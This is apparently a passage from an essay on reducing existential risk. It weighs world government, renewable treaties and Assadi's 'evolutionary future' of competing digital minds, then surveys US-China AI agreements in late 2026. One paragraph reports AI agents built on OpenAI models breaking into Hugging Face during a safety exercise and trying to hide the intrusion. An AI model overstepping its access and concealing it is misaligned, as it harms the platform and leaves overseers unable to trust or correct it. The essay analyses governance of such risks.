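The world government adds 1% of the future's value by preventing extinction but removes 5% by making the future worse. Anyone who aimed only to minimise the chance of existential catastrophe would still choose it, because a 5% loss is too small to count as an existential catastrophe. The essay uses this example to argue against Bostrom's rule that people who want to do the most good should simply maximise the chance of avoiding existential catastrophe.

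Whether a world government is worth the 5% loss depends on how long the danger lasts. If the 1% risk recurred every century and only a world government could remove it, the chance of surviving without one would be 95.1% after five centuries and 94.1% after six. A world government therefore becomes the better choice if the danger lasts about six centuries or more, provided that nearly all of the future's value comes later. If the risk never fell, humanity could expect only about 99 more centuries without a world government, and accepting the loss would be an easy decision. But people who expect the risk to fall soon by other means have good reason to refuse permanent restrictions.

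The essay recommends postponing irreversible decisions where possible, for example by making major treaties lapse unless countries renew them. This protects later generations from their ancestors' mistakes, but each renewal is also a chance for the treaty to fail. A treaty that must be renewed every 50 years, with a 99% chance of success each time, would last about 5,000 years on average. That is ample for a temporary arrangement, but too short for one that must protect humanity for a million years.

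Avoiding central control does not guarantee people the future they want either. Assadi describes an "evolutionary future", in which competition pushes the world in a direction that almost nobody would have chosen. His example is agriculture. Early farmers were more malnourished and diseased than hunter-gatherers, but farming fed more people on the same land, and larger farming populations tended to win fights over territory. Hunter-gatherers had to move, die or take up farming.

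Something similar could happen with digital minds, which might be easy to copy and modify. Those that worked hardest would spread, and they might gradually lose any trait that did not help them compete. In an extreme case that Assadi takes from Bostrom, they might stop being conscious. In space, settlers that used all their resources to claim more territory could likewise displace those that did not. Once technology stopped advancing, there might be nothing left to disturb the result, which would be stable without anyone having planned it.

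Assadi thinks such a future would be hard to avoid without a world government, strong coordination among many powers, or a strong advantage for defence. Defence helps because a group that nobody can conquer can survive even if it lives inefficiently. The remote Andaman Islanders, for example, kept their way of life partly because farmers could not reach them. This is a reason to pursue d/acc beyond preventing catastrophe, although strong defences would protect a cruel regime just as well.

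Assadi estimates the lowest probability of an evolutionary future that someone can consistently hold by multiplying three chances: that there is no world government, that there is then no strong coordination, and that there is then no strong defensive advantage. Someone who puts each chance at 50% should put the probability at 12.5% or more, assuming humanity survives that long. To get below 1%, they would have to be almost 80% confident at each step that the government, coordination or defensive advantage will exist. The method assumes that competition always wins if all three are absent. Assadi leaves open how bad an evolutionary future would be, and warns that trying to prevent it could itself create serious risks.

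### AI coordination in late 2026

The AI agreements that governments and companies have made so far are much weaker than any of these proposals. On 29 September 2026, Donald Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a White House accord on AI safety (Associated Press, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, 2026). The companies promised internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee to oversee safety. The accord is voluntary, so a company that believes it is falling behind can ignore it and would face some embarrassment but no legal penalty.

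A few days earlier, the United States and China had agreed to hold regular talks on the risks and benefits of AI. Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that the first meeting was due by November. The two governments also agreed on a channel for warning each other about AI incidents, according to the official statements in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). The United States calls the talks the Super Intelligence Dialogue, using Trump's preferred term for AI, while China calls them the AI Dialogue.

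Recent accidents show why such a channel might be useful. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* mentions nearly 700 AI agents, built with OpenAI models, that broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a safety exercise and tried to hide the break-in. If American agents did this to a Chinese hospital or power company, Beijing might take it for a deliberate attack. A prompt explanation, if Beijing believed it, could prevent retaliation, as the nuclear hotline was meant to do.

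Paul Triolo, an analyst of Chinese technology policy, told VOA that both governments would first have to require their companies to report serious incidents. They would then have to agree which incidents were serious enough to pass on, and employ technical staff to handle the messages. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported on 17 November that neither government had publicly explained who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

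The American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, had set out more ambitious plans a week earlier. According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. Yeni Safak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance* reports that he has also said the talks could cover uncontrollable AI agents and the spread of cyber and biological weapons to non-state groups. Both governments would benefit from progress on these problems, whichever leads in AI. China also wants the United Nations to have a central role in governing AI.

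Trump and Xi discussed AI again when they met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi called for both countries to guard against safety risks and keep AI under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). The next day, Bessent said the presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). This goes further than the 2024 agreement between Biden and Xi, which covered only nuclear weapons. But being "involved" could mean anything from making the decision to approving a machine's recommendation in a few seconds. Neither country can check what the other's officers do.

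The United States and China have continued to compete during their talks. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to certain advanced chips and servers, and China threatened countermeasures. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* says that China's account of the meeting included a promise of more cooperation on AI, but that the leaders announced no major breakthrough. Chris McGuire, a former official at the US National Security Council, has pointed out that the United States is ahead but China is close enough to think it can catch up. Neither side therefore has much reason to accept limits that would lock in the current ranking.

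None of these agreements lets one country inspect another's AI projects or penalize cheating. They could reduce the chance of a war caused by misunderstanding, and the habit of talking might make a stronger agreement easier to reach later. They would do little to stop a country from secretly racing to build superintelligence.

| Route | Dangers it covers | Central control it requires |
|---|---|---|
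| World government with universal surveillance | Most man-made dangers, except hidden ones and those from the government itself | Complete |
| Strict control of scarce inputs, such as synthetic DNA and AI chips | Dangers that depend on those inputs, for as long as they remain scarce | Strong control over a few suppliers, in every country that has them |
| Defensive technology | Many pathogens and cyberattacks, but probably not hostile superintelligence | Little beyond ordinary national regulation |
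| Treaties that AI monitors and governments enforce | War, arms races and secret weapons programmes, if the AI is trustworthy | None above the governments |
| Treaties that AI enforces by itself | The same dangers, and misuse by individuals if the AI also polices them | Complete within the treaty's scope, with the AI as controller |
| Threats to sabotage rival AI projects | A visible attempt by one state to dominate through AI | None over the great powers, which would restrict everyone else |
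| Agreements in force in late 2026 | Misunderstandings after AI incidents, and some careless development | None |
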